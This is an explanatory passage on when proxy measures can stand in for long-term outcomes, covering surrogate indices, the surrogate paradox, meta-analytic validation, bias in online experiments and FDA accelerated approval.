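If surrogacy holds, the ministry can use one prediction function for both kinds of class, and if comparability holds, it can take that function from the older records. Because assignment is random, the difference between the two averages is then an effect of class size. Athey and colleagues say that earlier work on surrogate endpoints relied on comparability without stating it.

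Surrogacy is more plausible with several proxies. A smaller class might make pupils better at working with others, which could raise their earnings without raising their test scores. An index that includes a measure of social skills would pick up some of this effect. Extra proxies also help when a treatment can easily raise one of them. Athey and colleagues give the example of clicks on an advertisement, which may predict purchases well as long as the advertisements are informative. A clickbait advertisement gets clicks from people with no interest in the product. Those people probably won't spend much time on the seller's website, so an index that includes time on the site will predict purchases more accurately.

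### Nine years of employment from six quarters

Athey and colleagues tested the index on a programme whose long-term effect they already knew. In the late 1980s, a Californian programme called Greater Avenues for Independence helped welfare recipients find work, and evaluators randomly assigned people to the programme or to a control group. In Riverside, the programme group had 4,405 people and the control group had 1,040. Over the next nine years (36 quarters), the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points.

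To test whether a shorter study could have shown this, Athey and colleagues set aside the long-term results from Riverside. Their second dataset covered 13,725 people from Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, and they ignored which of them had been in the programme. From these records they estimated how background and the first six quarters of employment, earnings and welfare receipt predicted employment over nine years. When they applied the resulting index to Riverside, the estimated effect was 6.1 points.

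Assuming that the early effect would last would have given an estimate of 11.7 points, which is too high because the programme's effect was large at first and then faded. That method needed more than 25 quarters of data to get within two standard errors of the true result. The index was also more precise than the nine-year experiment, since it leaves out variation in later employment that the proxies don't predict. Athey and colleagues report a 35 per cent reduction in standard errors, though the standard errors they list for employment are 0.6 points for the index and 1.2 for the experiment, a reduction of half.

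This was a fairly easy test for a proxy. The first six quarters make up a sixth of the nine years, so the 11.7-point effect in those quarters directly contributes about 2 of the 6.4 points. The index had to predict only the rest, and it did so from earlier values of the same outcome, which is much easier than predicting survival from a heart recording.

Because Athey and colleagues had the full data, they could also test the assumptions. When they used proxies from a single quarter, being in the programme still predicted 5.2 points more employment among people with the same proxies and background, so surrogacy clearly failed. With six quarters the difference was 0.4 points, which could easily be chance. Comparability failed even with six quarters, as employment in Riverside was 1.1 points lower than among similar people elsewhere. If this gap were uniform, it would not bias the estimated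 effect, because it would lower true employment equally for people in the programme and those outside it, and so cancel out in the comparison. The estimate would be biased if the gap varied with the proxies.

### The surrogate paradox

Suppose a drug improves the proxy by 1 unit, and each unit cuts the risk of death by 2 percentage points. The drug also has a toxic effect, unrelated to the proxy, that adds 3 points. The total change in risk is

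(−2 × 1) + 3 = +1 point.

If 10 per cent of patients would have died without the drug, 11 per cent will die with it, but someone looking only at the proxy would predict 8 per cent. This is an example of the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves the proxy and a better proxy goes with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. The paradox occurs here even though the proxy is a cause of survival. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) points out that knowing a proxy affects the goal is not enough to rule the paradox out. Encainide and flecainide may have harmed patients in this way, but nobody can be sure because the mechanism is unknown.

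Confounding can produce the paradox without any separate toxic effect. Randomly assigning a drug does not prevent some other factor from influencing both the proxy and the goal. Suppose that unfit patients have 10 units of some substance in their blood and a 10 per cent risk of death, while fit patients have 12 units and a 4 per cent risk. Across these patients, each extra unit is associated with a risk 3 percentage points lower. But each unit actually adds 1 point of risk, and fit patients are safer only because fitness itself lowers their risk by 8 points. A drug that raises everyone's level by 1 unit would therefore appear likely to cut the risk by 3 points, but it would actually raise it by 1.

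A proxy can carry the whole effect in the causal sense and still fail Prentice's criterion. In this example, the drug's whole effect passes through the substance, but the surrogacy assumption fails because some of a treated patient's level comes from the drug. A treated patient will therefore tend to be less fit than an untreated patient with the same level, so knowing who took the drug still helps to predict who will die.

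The paradox can also arise when a drug improves the proxy in some patients but the proxy affects risk in others. Suppose that for half of patients, the drug improves the proxy by 3 units, but the proxy has no effect on their risk. For the other half, the drug worsens the proxy by 1 unit, and each unit of improvement in the proxy cuts the risk by 4 points. On average, the drug improves the proxy by 1 unit and each unit cuts the risk by 2 points, as in the case of the toxic drug. But the average risk rises by 2 points, because it rises by 4 points in the second half and stays the same in the first. A researcher who could tell the two halves apart could avoid the mistake by making a separate prediction for each.

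Averages can also hide harm to individuals. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) describes cases in which a treatment makes nobody's proxy worse, and a better proxy makes nobody's outcome worse, yet the treatment harms some people.

The surrogacy assumption fails in all three numerical examples, which is the best argument for insisting on it. If it had held and the records had been comparable, the index would have given the right answer even for an untried drug.

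Insisting on the full assumption may be excessive for someone who only wants to know whether a treatment helps. Statisticians have been looking for conditions that exclude the paradox since at least 2007, according to the review in *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026). *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives one set:

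- With or without the treatment, people with a better proxy tend to have a better outcome.
- The treatment makes people more likely to exceed any given level of the proxy, or at least no less likely.
- Treated people do at least as well as untreated people with the same proxy value.

Surrogacy requires treated people to do exactly as well as untreated people with the same proxy value. The weaker condition allows a treatment to have extra benefits that the proxy misses, as long as it has no extra harms. The toxic drug fails this weaker condition because treated patients' risk is 3 points higher than that of untreated patients with the same proxy value.

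### Why the surrogacy assumption is hard to check

Suppose a researcher studying the toxic drug has a short trial, in which the drug improved the proxy by 1 unit, and hospital records, in which each unit better on the proxy goes with a 2-point lower risk of death. These data would look the same whether the toxic effect added 3 points to the risk or none, because the trial ended before anyone died and the patients in the records never took the drug. Athey and colleagues prove more generally that when no dataset contains both the treatment and the goal, the assumptions behind the index have no testable implications.

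In their job-training data, without assuming surrogacy, six quarters of proxies imply only that the programme changed employment by between −18.6 and +12.4 percentage points, so a researcher couldn't tell whether it helped or harmed people. With surrogacy but without comparability, the range is −7.6 to +19.4.

A researcher who can't rule out an effect that bypasses the proxies may still be able to put an upper limit on its size. Athey and colleagues show that if this effect is at most *c*, and the other assumptions hold, the true effect is within *c* of the index's estimate. In the drug example, the estimate is a 2-point fall in risk. If toxicology gives good reason to think that any side effect changes the risk by less than 1 point, the drug must reduce deaths. If the side effect could be as large as 3 points, the drug might increase them. Few proxies carry *exactly* the whole effect, so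 the strict view is most useful when read this way. But the value of *c* has to come from outside the two datasets.

Researchers can partly check a proxy while a study is still running. Three years into a job programme, for example, they can see whether data from the first six quarters would have predicted its effect on employment in the third year. This check can't reveal an effect that begins in the fifth year. Athey and colleagues also suggest building a library of indices that have matched long-term results in past studies, so that researchers can rely partly on a track record instead of an assumption.

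Hung and Chen (2026), in *The Proximal Surrogate Index*, relax a different assumption by allowing for a hidden factor, such as motivation, that affects both the proxies and the goal. If motivated people find work sooner after a training course and also earn more ten years later, the standard index gives early employment too much credit. Hung and Chen's method needs two indicators of the hidden factor. One could be a test taken before the course, which neither the course nor early jobs could have affected. The other could be a survey of confidence after the course, provided that it doesn't help predict later earnings once motivation and early employment are held fixed. A researcher can use both to work out how much of the link between early employment and later earnings is due to motivation.

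Hung and Chen report that their estimates come close to the experimental results for Job Corps, a US training programme, in settings where the standard index is biased. The method could help with the substance in the blood if doctors had two suitable indicators of fitness. It would not help with the toxic drug, because it still requires the treatment to affect the goal only through the proxies. Hung and Chen say that no method can identify such a direct effect when the treatment and the goal never appear in the same data.

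### When part of the effect bypasses the proxy

Companies that run online experiments often have to decide before most of the results are in. They may want to know whether a change will keep customers for 90 days, but have 90 days of data for only the first few who joined. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (Chen, September 2026) compares seven ways of handling this in simulations where the true effect is known. In the main comparison, the company knows the proxy for all 10,000 customers and the goal for 2,000 of them.

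When the proxy carried the whole effect, the index had about a third of the error of an estimate from the 2,000 customers alone, and its 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true effect about 95 per cent of the time. When a fifth of the effect bypassed the proxy, the intervals contained the true effect only 68.2 per cent of the time. This fell to 2.1 per cent at two-fifths and to zero at three-fifths. The index becomes unreliable so quickly because its intervals are narrow, so even a modest bias can make them miss the true effect.

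Chen also tested a method called PPI++, which makes similar predictions but uses the 2,000 customers with known outcomes to correct them. Its intervals contained the true effect at least 95 per cent of the time, however much of the effect bypassed the proxy. But it was less precise, with an error only 28 per cent lower than that of the estimate from the 2,000 customers alone.

Chen found that a company often can't detect a failure of surrogacy by computing both estimates and checking for a large disagreement. When a fifth of the effect bypassed the proxy, this check raised a warning in only 13.6 per cent of simulations. A bypass of about 9 to 37 per cent of the effect was large enough to make the index's intervals unreliable but would go unnoticed at least half the time. With 100,000 customers, that range fell to between 3 and 16 per cent. A larger experiment makes a bypass of a given size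 easier to detect, but it also narrows the intervals, so a smaller bypass is enough to make them unreliable.

The same thing happened with real data from an email campaign with 64,000 customers. The index was off by 24.9 per cent and its intervals contained the right answer 7.2 per cent of the time, but the warning appeared in only 11 per cent of the trials that Chen ran on the data. Chen recommends PPI++ as the main analysis, with the index as a secondary check. But PPI++ needs some outcomes from the current experiment, so it can't help a ministry whose pupils won't have earnings for another twenty years. It also needs the customers with known outcomes to resemble the rest. When the treatment's effect changed as new customers joined, the PPI++ intervals contained the right answer only 57 per cent of the time.

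An index with misleading intervals can still lead to good decisions. Where a fifth of the effect bypassed the proxy, the index gave an estimate of about 0.15 when the true effect was 0.19, and a company would go ahead on either figure. Chen also simulated a company that ran 200 experiments and launched every change that showed a statistically significant benefit. In one version, part of the effect bypassed the proxy in 30 per cent of the experiments, always in the same direction as the rest of the effect. The company lost 77 per cent of the possible gains when it relied only on known outcomes, 66 per cent with PPI++ and 40 per cent with the index. The index did best because its intervals, though the least trustworthy, were also the narrowest, so more of the small improvements counted as significant.

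This advantage depends on the effect that bypasses the proxy having the same sign as the effect that passes through it. In another simulation, a change moved the proxy in a direction associated with worse outcomes but also had a large direct benefit. The effect estimated from the index was −0.09, while the true effect was +0.41, so a company that relied on the index would have dropped a change that worked.

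## The view that a proxy must have predicted past effects

On this view, a proxy is justified by its record in past randomized trials, where effects on the proxy must have predicted effects on the goal. Suppose twenty past trials of cancer drugs measured both tumour shrinkage and survival, and the drugs that shrank tumours the most also lengthened lives the most. A doctor might then trust tumour shrinkage in the next trial without knowing how the drug works or whether it could affect survival in some other way. Part of the appeal is that a proxy with a good record need not meet Prentice's criterion. Buyse (2011), in *Statistical validation of surrogate outcome measures*, suggests that Prentice's definition may have made people too pessimistic about whether any measure could qualify.

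### Patients and trials

Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, turned the idea into a two-stage method. First, a statistician estimates the treatment's effect on the proxy and its effect on the goal in each trial. Then the statistician plots each trial as a point, with the effect on the proxy along the bottom and the effect on the goal up the side, and fits a line through the points. The trial-level R² is the share of the variation in goal effects that the line accounts for. It ranges from 0, if the line accounts for none of the variation, to 1, if every point lies on the line.

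The method also produces an individual-level R², which measures how closely the proxy and the goal go together among patients in the same trial who had the same treatment. The two figures can be completely different. Suppose that five trials each test a different drug against a placebo:

| Drug | Effect on the proxy (units) | Effect on survival (months) |
|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +1 |
| B | +2 | +3 |
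| C | +3 | −2 |
| D | +4 | +1 |
| E | +5 | +2 |

Suppose also that within each group of patients, someone whose proxy is 1 unit better than the group's average lives about 1 month longer than average, with an individual-level R² of 0.95. Each drug shifts the proxy and the survival of everyone who takes it by the amounts in the table, so it leaves this pattern intact. But the best line through the five points is flat, so it predicts a gain of 1 month for any new drug, whatever it does to the proxy, and the trial-level R² is 0. A doctor could use the proxy to tell patients how long they are likely to live, but not to choose a drug. Drug C, for example, improved the proxy more than A or B did but shortened lives by 2 months.

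A proxy can also predict treatments' effects even if it predicts individual outcomes poorly. If a laboratory test is erratic, one patient's result is a poor guide to how long that patient will live. But the errors mostly cancel out in the average of a thousand patients, so drugs' effects on the test could still correlate with their effects on survival.

Buyse and colleagues call a proxy valid only if its individual-level and trial-level R² are both close to 1. They think a high individual-level R² makes a causal link between the proxy and the goal likely, but a shared cause such as fitness can also produce a high value. The trial-level R² is the one that matters for choosing treatments.

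They tried the method on four trials, with 1,194 patients, that compared two combinations of drugs for advanced ovarian cancer. The proxy was the time until the cancer progressed or the patient died, and the goal was survival. Four trials were too few to analyse, so they divided the two larger ones into treatment centres, which gave them 50 units of between 2 and 274 patients. The trial-level R² was 0.94 and the individual-level R² was 0.89. They then used the centres in the larger trials to predict the results of the smaller trials. In the trial with 274 patients, adding a drug lengthened the typical time to progression by about 28 per cent. The predicted gain in survival was about 19 per cent and the actual gain about 15 per cent, though the prediction was too imprecise to rule out no gain. They concluded that time to progression could stand in for survival, but that it would save little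 time, because most patients died within a year of progression.

Their other example was a trial in 36 centres of a treatment for an eye disease that gradually destroys sight. The proxy was the change in vision after six months, and the goal was the change after a year. The trial-level R² was 0.69 and the individual-level R² was 0.48, and they rejected the proxy even though it was an earlier measurement of the same thing.

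### The smallest proxy effect that predicts a benefit

When the record is imperfect, a large enough effect on the proxy can still be good evidence that a treatment helps. Suppose that the line through the past trials passes through the origin with a slope of 0.5, so each unit of improvement in the proxy predicts half a unit of improvement in the goal. Suppose also that 95 per cent of new trials should fall within 1.0 of the line on either side. If a new drug improves the proxy by *x*, its effect on the goal should lie between

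0.5*x* − 1.0 and 0.5*x* + 1.0.

The whole range is above zero only if *x* is more than 2.0. A drug that improves the proxy by 1.6 has a range of −0.2 to 1.8, so it might do harm. A drug that improves it by 3.0 has a range of 0.5 to 2.5.

Statisticians call this minimum the surrogate threshold effect. It rises as the record gets weaker. With a margin of 2.0 instead of 1.0, the proxy effect would have to exceed 4.0. In the five-drug example, no proxy effect would be large enough, because the line is flat. The margin also tends to widen for proxy effects larger than any in the past trials.

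Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care, or IQWiG, uses this minimum in a procedure it proposed for assessing cancer drugs. IQWiG's *Validity of surrogate endpoints in oncology* (2011) starts from the correlation, *R*, between effects on the proxy and effects on the goal. If a highly reliable study has estimated *R*, the assessors proceed as follows:

- If *R* is at least 0.85, the proxy is valid, and an effect on it can count as proof of an effect on the goal.
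- If *R* is 0.7 or less, the proxy is invalid, and they draw no conclusion from it.
- If *R* is in between, they compare the new drug's proxy effect with the minimum.

The proxy effect in the new trial is an estimate, so IQWiG requires its whole confidence interval to lie above the minimum. Suppose the minimum is 2.0 and a drug improves the proxy by 2.6, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.8 to 3.4 and an 80 per cent interval of 2.1 to 3.1. Only the 80 per cent interval is wholly above 2.0, so the assessors could report at most an "indication" of a benefit. If the 95 per cent interval had also been wholly above 2.0, they could have reported "proof".

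These thresholds are for *R*, and the equivalent values of R² are about 0.72 and 0.49. The eye-disease proxy had an *R* of about 0.83, so its validity would be unclear under this procedure, although Buyse and colleagues rejected it. *Survival and Surrogate Biomarkers in Interventional Oncology Trials* (Gonzalez, Swersky and Salem, 2026) gives a stricter threshold, describing an R² of 0.85, or an *R* of about 0.92, as the usual sign of a strong proxy. It cites an estimate that 23 per cent of cancer proxies reach this threshold. IQWiG acknowledges that no threshold is generally accepted.

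Uncertainty about *R* makes even the lower standard hard to meet. According to *Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment* (van de Weerdt, Duits and colleagues, 2026), the lower end of the 95 per cent confidence interval for *R* has to reach 0.85. By the usual approximation, this takes 15 trials for a proxy with an estimated *R* of 0.95, and 86 for one with an estimated *R* of 0.90. IQWiG reviewed 21 publications on proxies in colon and breast cancer and found none that consistently met recognized quality criteria. Two studies found a high correlation between disease-free survival and overall survival in early colon cancer, but IQWiG considered both too unreliable to prove that the proxy was valid.

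### Errors that the two estimates share

A strong trial-level association can also appear when the treatments have no effect, because both estimates usually come from the same people. Suppose a company randomly divides its customers into two groups and shows both the same website. By chance, one group contains a few more keen shoppers, so it both clicks and spends more. If the company does this a hundred times and plots the differences in spending against the differences in clicks, the points will slope upwards, even though none of the experiments changed anything. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) points out that analysts can see this by randomly reshuffling which customers count as treated. The reshuffled experiments have no true effects, but they still show strong relationships between metrics.

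Provenzano (2026), in *The Noise Is the Signal*, sets out the problem as a sum. Each estimated effect is a true effect plus a chance error, and the errors are unrelated to the true effects, so across experiments

Cov(estimated proxy effect, estimated goal effect) = Σ₁₂ + Ω₁₂.

Here Σ₁₂ is the covariance of the true effects, which the company wants to know, and Ω₁₂ is the covariance of the errors. In placebo experiments Σ₁₂ is zero, so the whole relationship comes from Ω₁₂.

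An analyst finds Ω₁₂ for one experiment by dividing the covariance of clicks and spending among individual customers by the number of customers in each group, then adding the two results. If the covariance among customers is 50 and each group has 1,000 people, Ω₁₂ is 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1. If Σ₁₂ is 0.02, the company will observe a covariance of about 0.12, six times the true value. With 100,000 people in each group, it will observe about 0.021.

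An association among individuals can therefore be mistaken for an association among trials. This may have happened in the ovarian cancer study, where some units had very few patients and the proxy was closely associated with survival within each unit. Buyse and colleagues also fitted a model that separates true effects from errors. It gave a similar trial-level R² of 0.95, but the standard error was 0.098 instead of 0.017, so the association was estimated less precisely than the first analysis suggested.

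One remedy is to estimate Ω₁₂ and subtract it. Another is to split the people in each experiment at random into two halves, then estimate the proxy effect from one half and the goal effect from the other. The true effects are the same in both halves, but a surplus of keen shoppers in one half doesn't affect the estimate from the other. The errors are therefore independent, so the covariance of the estimates equals Σ₁₂ on average. However, each estimate is noisier because it uses only half the people.

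Provenzano, who works for the online retailer Zalando, argues that a company choosing among many possible proxies may do better to leave the shared error in. Suppose that proxy A has a Σ₁₂ of 1.0 and an Ω₁₂ of 1.0, while proxy B has a Σ₁₂ of 0.8 and an Ω₁₂ of 0.4. A is the better proxy. With the shared error left in, the company compares 2.0 with 1.2, a gap of 0.8. Subtracting the error shrinks the gap to 0.2. The company has a limited number of experiments, so its estimates of these covariances are noisy, and subtracting the error doesn't reduce that noise. To rank A above B as reliably as before, the company would need a quarter of the noise, and therefore sixteen times as many experiments.

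This argument works only if better proxies tend to have larger shared errors. Provenzano found that they did in an archive of 262 experiments with 69 possible proxies. Ranking the proxies by shared error had a rank correlation of 0.65 with ranking them by the split-sample method. In simulations based on the archive, a method that left the error in put 82 per cent of pairs of proxies in the right order, compared with 64 per cent for a method that removed all of it. When Provenzano set the shared error to zero in the simulation, the first method got only 60 per cent right, so the shared error had been improving its rankings.

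The evidence comes from one company, where only about a tenth of the variation in measured effects on the goal was real. With enough experiments, removing the error would give better rankings. Most of the 69 proxies were combinations of the same 14 metrics. Among those 14 alone, the rank correlation was 0.50, with a confidence interval that included zero. The methods ranked in nearly the order the simulation predicted when Provenzano compared them on held-out real experiments, but no single difference was statistically significant.

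Elsewhere the pattern could be the opposite. Customers who click more may generally buy more, even though clickbait raises clicks and lowers purchases. Clicks would then have a large shared error with purchases and be a bad proxy. Even if the ranking is correct, the best of 69 proxies may still not be good enough to use. To work out the smallest proxy effect that predicts a benefit, a company still needs to know how the true effects are related.

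### Which past trials count

The main objection to relying on a record is that it may hold only for the kind of treatment that produced it. IQWiG warns that a proxy's validity can be specific to both the disease and the treatment. All 50 units in the ovarian cancer study compared the same two drug combinations, so their results are weak evidence about any other drug. Sigerson and colleagues give the example of a social media company that applies a proxy learned from experiments on notifications to a change in how it ranks posts. In another of their examples, a company finds that engagement after 7 days has predicted engagement after 60, then tries to raise the 7-day figure by sending a notification every 7 days. The past experiments raised early engagement in other ways, so they are poor evidence about the effect of these notifications.

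The trials that measured the goal may also be unusual. According to Sigerson and colleagues, teams usually stop an ordinary experiment early if it has very good or very bad effects, so the long experiments tend to have moderate effects. Teams are especially likely to stop the obviously harmful ones, which leaves less evidence about harm than about benefit. If the long experiments changed the proxy by between −1 and +2 points, a forecast for a new feature that changes it by −5 depends on the assumption that the line continues in the same direction.

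Defenders of the view can reply that past trials are relevant when their treatments worked the same way as the new one. Sigerson and colleagues suggest comparing experiments that affect the same mechanisms. Sawicki says in *IQWiG Methoden* that the institute usually accepts a proxy only when there is statistical evidence from treatments with a comparable mechanism of action.

This reply reintroduces mechanisms into a view that was supposed to do without them, but it requires much less knowledge than the surrogacy assumption does. Consider again the drug that cuts the risk of death by 2 percentage points for each unit of improvement in the proxy, but adds 3 points through a toxic effect. Suppose several earlier drugs had the same toxic effect and improved the proxy by different amounts. Their trials would lie on the line

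change in risk = 3 − 2*x*,

where *x* is the improvement in the proxy. A drug that improves the proxy by 3 units, for example, lowers the risk by 3 points. A doctor who used this line would correctly predict the effect of another drug of the same kind, and would know that it must improve the proxy by more than 1.5 units to do any good. The doctor wouldn't need to know that the toxic effect existed, only that the new drug worked like the old ones. If the new drug had a different side effect, the prediction would be wrong.

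The first drug of a new kind has no record, and narrow classes contain few trials each. Thirty trials divided equally among six mechanisms leave five per mechanism, far fewer than the 15 needed even when the estimated correlation is 0.95. *Bayesian hierarchical meta‐analytic methods for modeling surrogate relationships* (2020) offers a compromise, a hierarchical model in which the relationship can vary between classes of treatment, but the estimate for a class with few trials can also draw on data from the others. A wide class is also less of a problem if the relationship has been the same across it. Buyse and colleagues argue that differences between trials in patients, designs and treatments should increase confidence in a proxy when the relationship holds despite them.

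Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Many Hands Make Light Work*, select comparable experiments without identifying a mechanism. They used 196 past experiments at DoorDash, a food delivery company, to predict effects on day 55 from the first 20 days. For each new experiment, their method finds past experiments whose early effects followed a similar path and fits a line to only those. It predicts the long-term effect directly from short-term effects, so it doesn't need the surrogacy assumption, and they report that it improved on competing methods. But matching experiments on their early effects can miss a delayed side effect. Two drugs could have identical effects for 20 days even if one was slowly damaging the liver, and only someone who knew how the drugs worked would have a reason to treat them differently.

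## The view that a proxy must only improve the decision

Doctors who insist on a record of past trials, or on proof that the proxy accounts for the drug's whole effect, have to wait for the survival results when a drug is the first of its kind. Some of their patients will die in the meantime. On a third view, a flawed proxy is justified whenever acting on it can be expected to do better than waiting, so the same proxy can be good enough for one decision and too weak for another.

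### Acting early or waiting

Suppose a drug has passed a proxy test, such as shrinking tumours in a small trial, and it works with probability *p*. If it works, each year of early use brings a benefit *b*. If it doesn't, each year brings a harm *h*, such as side effects. The expected value of a year of early use is

*pb* − (1 − *p*)*h*,

and the value of waiting is zero. Acting early is therefore better when *p* is greater than

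*h* / (*b* + *h*).

If *b* is 6 and *h* is 2, the threshold is 2/8, or 0.25. A drug with a 40 per cent chance of working has an expected value of 2.4 − 1.2 = 1.2 a year, so doctors should use it even though it probably won't work.

A proxy is useful here if it moves *p* across the threshold. Suppose 20 per cent of new drugs work, so that without a test doctors should wait. The test passes 80 per cent of the drugs that work and 30 per cent of those that don't. Out of 100 drugs, 16 that work and 24 that don't will pass, so *p* is 16/40 = 0.4 for a drug that passes. Most of the drugs that pass are failures, but the test still improves the decision. If it passed 60 per cent of the failures, *p* would be 0.25, and doctors should still wait even when a drug passed.

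The simple threshold applies only if the survival results eventually arrive, harm ends when they do, and the drug is free. If any of these conditions is not met, the threshold is higher.

Suppose the results are three years away and a drug that doesn't work also does irreversible damage worth 12. Early use gains 3 × 6 = 18 if the drug works and loses 3 × 2 + 12 = 18 if it doesn't, so the threshold is 0.5. If the results were six years away, the threshold would fall to 24/60 = 0.4, because the irreversible damage would be the same but patients would lose more by waiting. Irreversible harm is therefore a stronger reason to wait when the results are coming soon.

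The cost of treatment affects the threshold in a similar way. If each year of treatment costs the equivalent of 1 unit of benefit, whether or not the drug works, the threshold is (2 + 1)/8 = 0.375.

Early adoption can also stop anyone from measuring the goal. Patients who can get a drug from their doctor have less reason to join a trial that might give them something else, and a company that already sells the drug has less reason to finish the trial. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the trial never finishes, in which case a drug that doesn't work stays in use for another 20 years. That adds an expected six years of harm, a loss of 12, and the threshold is again 0.5. With all three complications, early use gains 15 if the drug works and loses 39 if it doesn't, so the threshold is 39/54, or 0.72.

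This arithmetic doesn't help if *p* is wrong. Before 1989, a doctor might have thought that a drug suppressing extra heartbeats had an 80 per cent chance of preventing deaths. That doctor would have prescribed it even if the possible harm was twice the possible benefit, because the threshold would have been only two-thirds. People who hold this view still need mechanisms or past trials to estimate *p*, but they disagree with defenders of the stricter views about how good the evidence has to be. IQWiG uses the same cut-off of 0.85 for a valid proxy in every cancer, whereas on this view the standard should depend on what patients could gain or lose.

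### Bias and noise

Even when the goal can be measured in time, a proxy may be the better guide because the direct measurement is too noisy. An estimate can be wrong on average, which is bias, or wrong by chance. If the bias is *B* and the chance error is *e*, the squared error is

(*B* + *e*)² = *B*² + 2*Be* + *e*².

Chance errors average zero, so the middle term disappears on average, and the average of *e*² is the variance. A direct measurement has no bias. The proxy is therefore more accurate when

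*B*² + variance of the proxy estimate < variance of the direct measurement.

Suppose a company tests a change to its website on two groups of 1,000 customers each. Its direct estimate of the effect on yearly spending has a variance of 9, while a forecast based on clicks has a variance of 1 but is 1 euro too high on average. The forecast's mean squared error is 1 + 1 = 2, compared with 9 for the direct estimate, so the forecast is more accurate. With 10,000 customers in each group, both variances are a tenth as large but the bias is unchanged. The forecast's error is then 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 and the direct estimate's is 0.9, so the company should use the direct estimate. The two are equally accurate at 8,000 customers per group.

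Athey and colleagues' index for the Californian job programme had half the standard error of the nine-year experiment, so by the same rule it would be more accurate as long as its bias was below about 1 percentage point.

At Zalando, the goal was profit during each experiment and the four weeks after it. Provenzano found that this was the noisiest of all 70 metrics. For the median proxy, 75.9 per cent of the variation in measured effects was real rather than noise, compared with about a tenth for profit. Provenzano doesn't claim that other companies' goals are this hard to measure.

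### Why the best proxy depends on sample size

Sensitive proxies are often poorly aligned with the goal. *Pareto optimal proxy metrics* (2023) reports that the more sensitive a proxy is in the short term, the less it detects movements in the long-term goal. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, combine the two properties in one measure, the correlation between the *estimated* effect on the proxy and the *true* effect on the goal:

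quality = *r* / √(1 + *N*/*V*).

Here *r* is the correlation between the true effects on the proxy and on the goal, *N* is the variance of the chance error in the proxy estimate, and *V* is the variance of the true effects on the proxy. Suppose that in a small experiment, proxy A has an *r* of 0.9 and an *N* eight times its *V*. Its quality is 0.9/√(1 + 8) = 0.3. Proxy B has an *r* of only 0.6, but its *N* is 0.44 times its *V*, so its quality is 0.6/√(1 + 0.44) = 0.5. In an experiment 100 times larger, *N* is 100 times smaller for both proxies. A's quality rises to 0.87 and B's to 0.60, so A becomes the better proxy.

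Tripuraneni and colleagues at Google tested this on 307 experiments with a recommendation system. They combined three proxies, weighting them according to the size of each experiment. The combination had a quality of 0.302 on experiments they had held back, compared with 0.258 for the best single proxy and 0.279 for an existing method with fixed weights. By their formula, which assumes normally distributed effects centred on zero, a quality of 0.302 means that the proxy gets the direction of the effect right about 60 per cent of the time, which is better than guessing but far from proof.

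### Blending the proxy with the goal

A company with both estimates can average them. If their chance errors are unrelated, the most accurate average weights each estimate in inverse proportion to its squared error. With 1,000 customers in each group, the company in the earlier example would put 82 per cent of the weight on the forecast from clicks, and the squared error would fall from 2 to about 1.6. With 10,000 customers it would put 45 per cent on the forecast, and with 100,000 only 8 per cent.

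Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, works out the weights for a company that wants the largest total gain from the changes it launches. ("North star" is the industry's name for the goal metric.) The company launches a change if the blended estimate is at least *z* standard errors above zero. For large enough experiments, the best weights are approximately proportional to

(*S* + (1 + *z*²)*N*)⁻¹ *γ*.

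*S* contains the variances and covariances of the true effects, *N* contains those of the chance errors, and *γ* contains the covariance of each metric's true effect with the true effect on the goal. The covariances in *N* account for errors that the two estimates share. As an experiment grows, *N* shrinks towards zero, leaving *S*⁻¹*γ*. Since *γ* is the goal's column of *S*, this puts all the weight on the goal. A higher *z* increases the influence of the chance errors, which shifts weight towards the more precise metric.

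Larger experiments increase the risk that relying on the proxy alone will lead to approving a change that has no effect on the goal, because they are better at detecting real effects on the proxy. A standard test of the goal wrongly approves such a change 5 per cent of the time, whatever the sample size. In Chou's simulations, the rate for a proxy rises with the sample size. When the true effects on the proxy and the goal have a correlation of 0.8, the simulation's settings imply a rate of about 28 per cent with 1,000 people in each group and 45 per cent with 20,000.

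Chou applied the method to 15 experiments at Netflix with 50 treatment groups, using clicks as the proxy for plays. About 60 per cent of the treatments had a statistically significant effect on clicks, but only about 25 per cent did on plays. The best blend of the two metrics used clicks alone when each group had fewer than about 2 million people. It put 52 per cent of the weight on clicks at 5 million, the typical size, and about 10 per cent at 25 million. The blend had a higher expected return than either metric alone at every size where it used both, though Chou calculated these returns from a model fitted to the same 15 experiments. Clicks alone also did better than plays alone at every size.

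Chou shows that the better a company's proxy is, the more the company gains by running many small experiments instead of a few large ones.

### Accelerated approval of drugs

Since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to approve some drugs before anyone knows whether they help patients live longer or feel better. Under the US Code's *Expedited approval of drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases or conditions*, a drug for a serious disease can get accelerated approval if it affects a surrogate endpoint that is "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit". The evidence can come from the disease's biology, among other sources, so the law requires neither Prentice's criterion nor a record of past trials. The FDA must also consider how severe and rare the disease is and whether patients have other treatments. This fits the act-or-wait threshold, since patients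 with no alternative usually have more to gain from a drug that works.

The FDA created the accelerated approval pathway mainly to approve HIV treatments faster. According to *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021*, 65 per cent of approvals in the first ten years were for infectious diseases, while 83 per cent of those from 2012 to 2021 were for cancer.

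The law is also meant to ensure that someone eventually measures the goal. The FDA can require the company to run a confirmatory trial, and must publish its reasons if it doesn't require one. It must set the trial's conditions by the date of approval, and can require the trial to be under way by then. If the company doesn't pursue the trial diligently, or the trial fails to confirm the benefit, the FDA can use a faster procedure to withdraw the drug.

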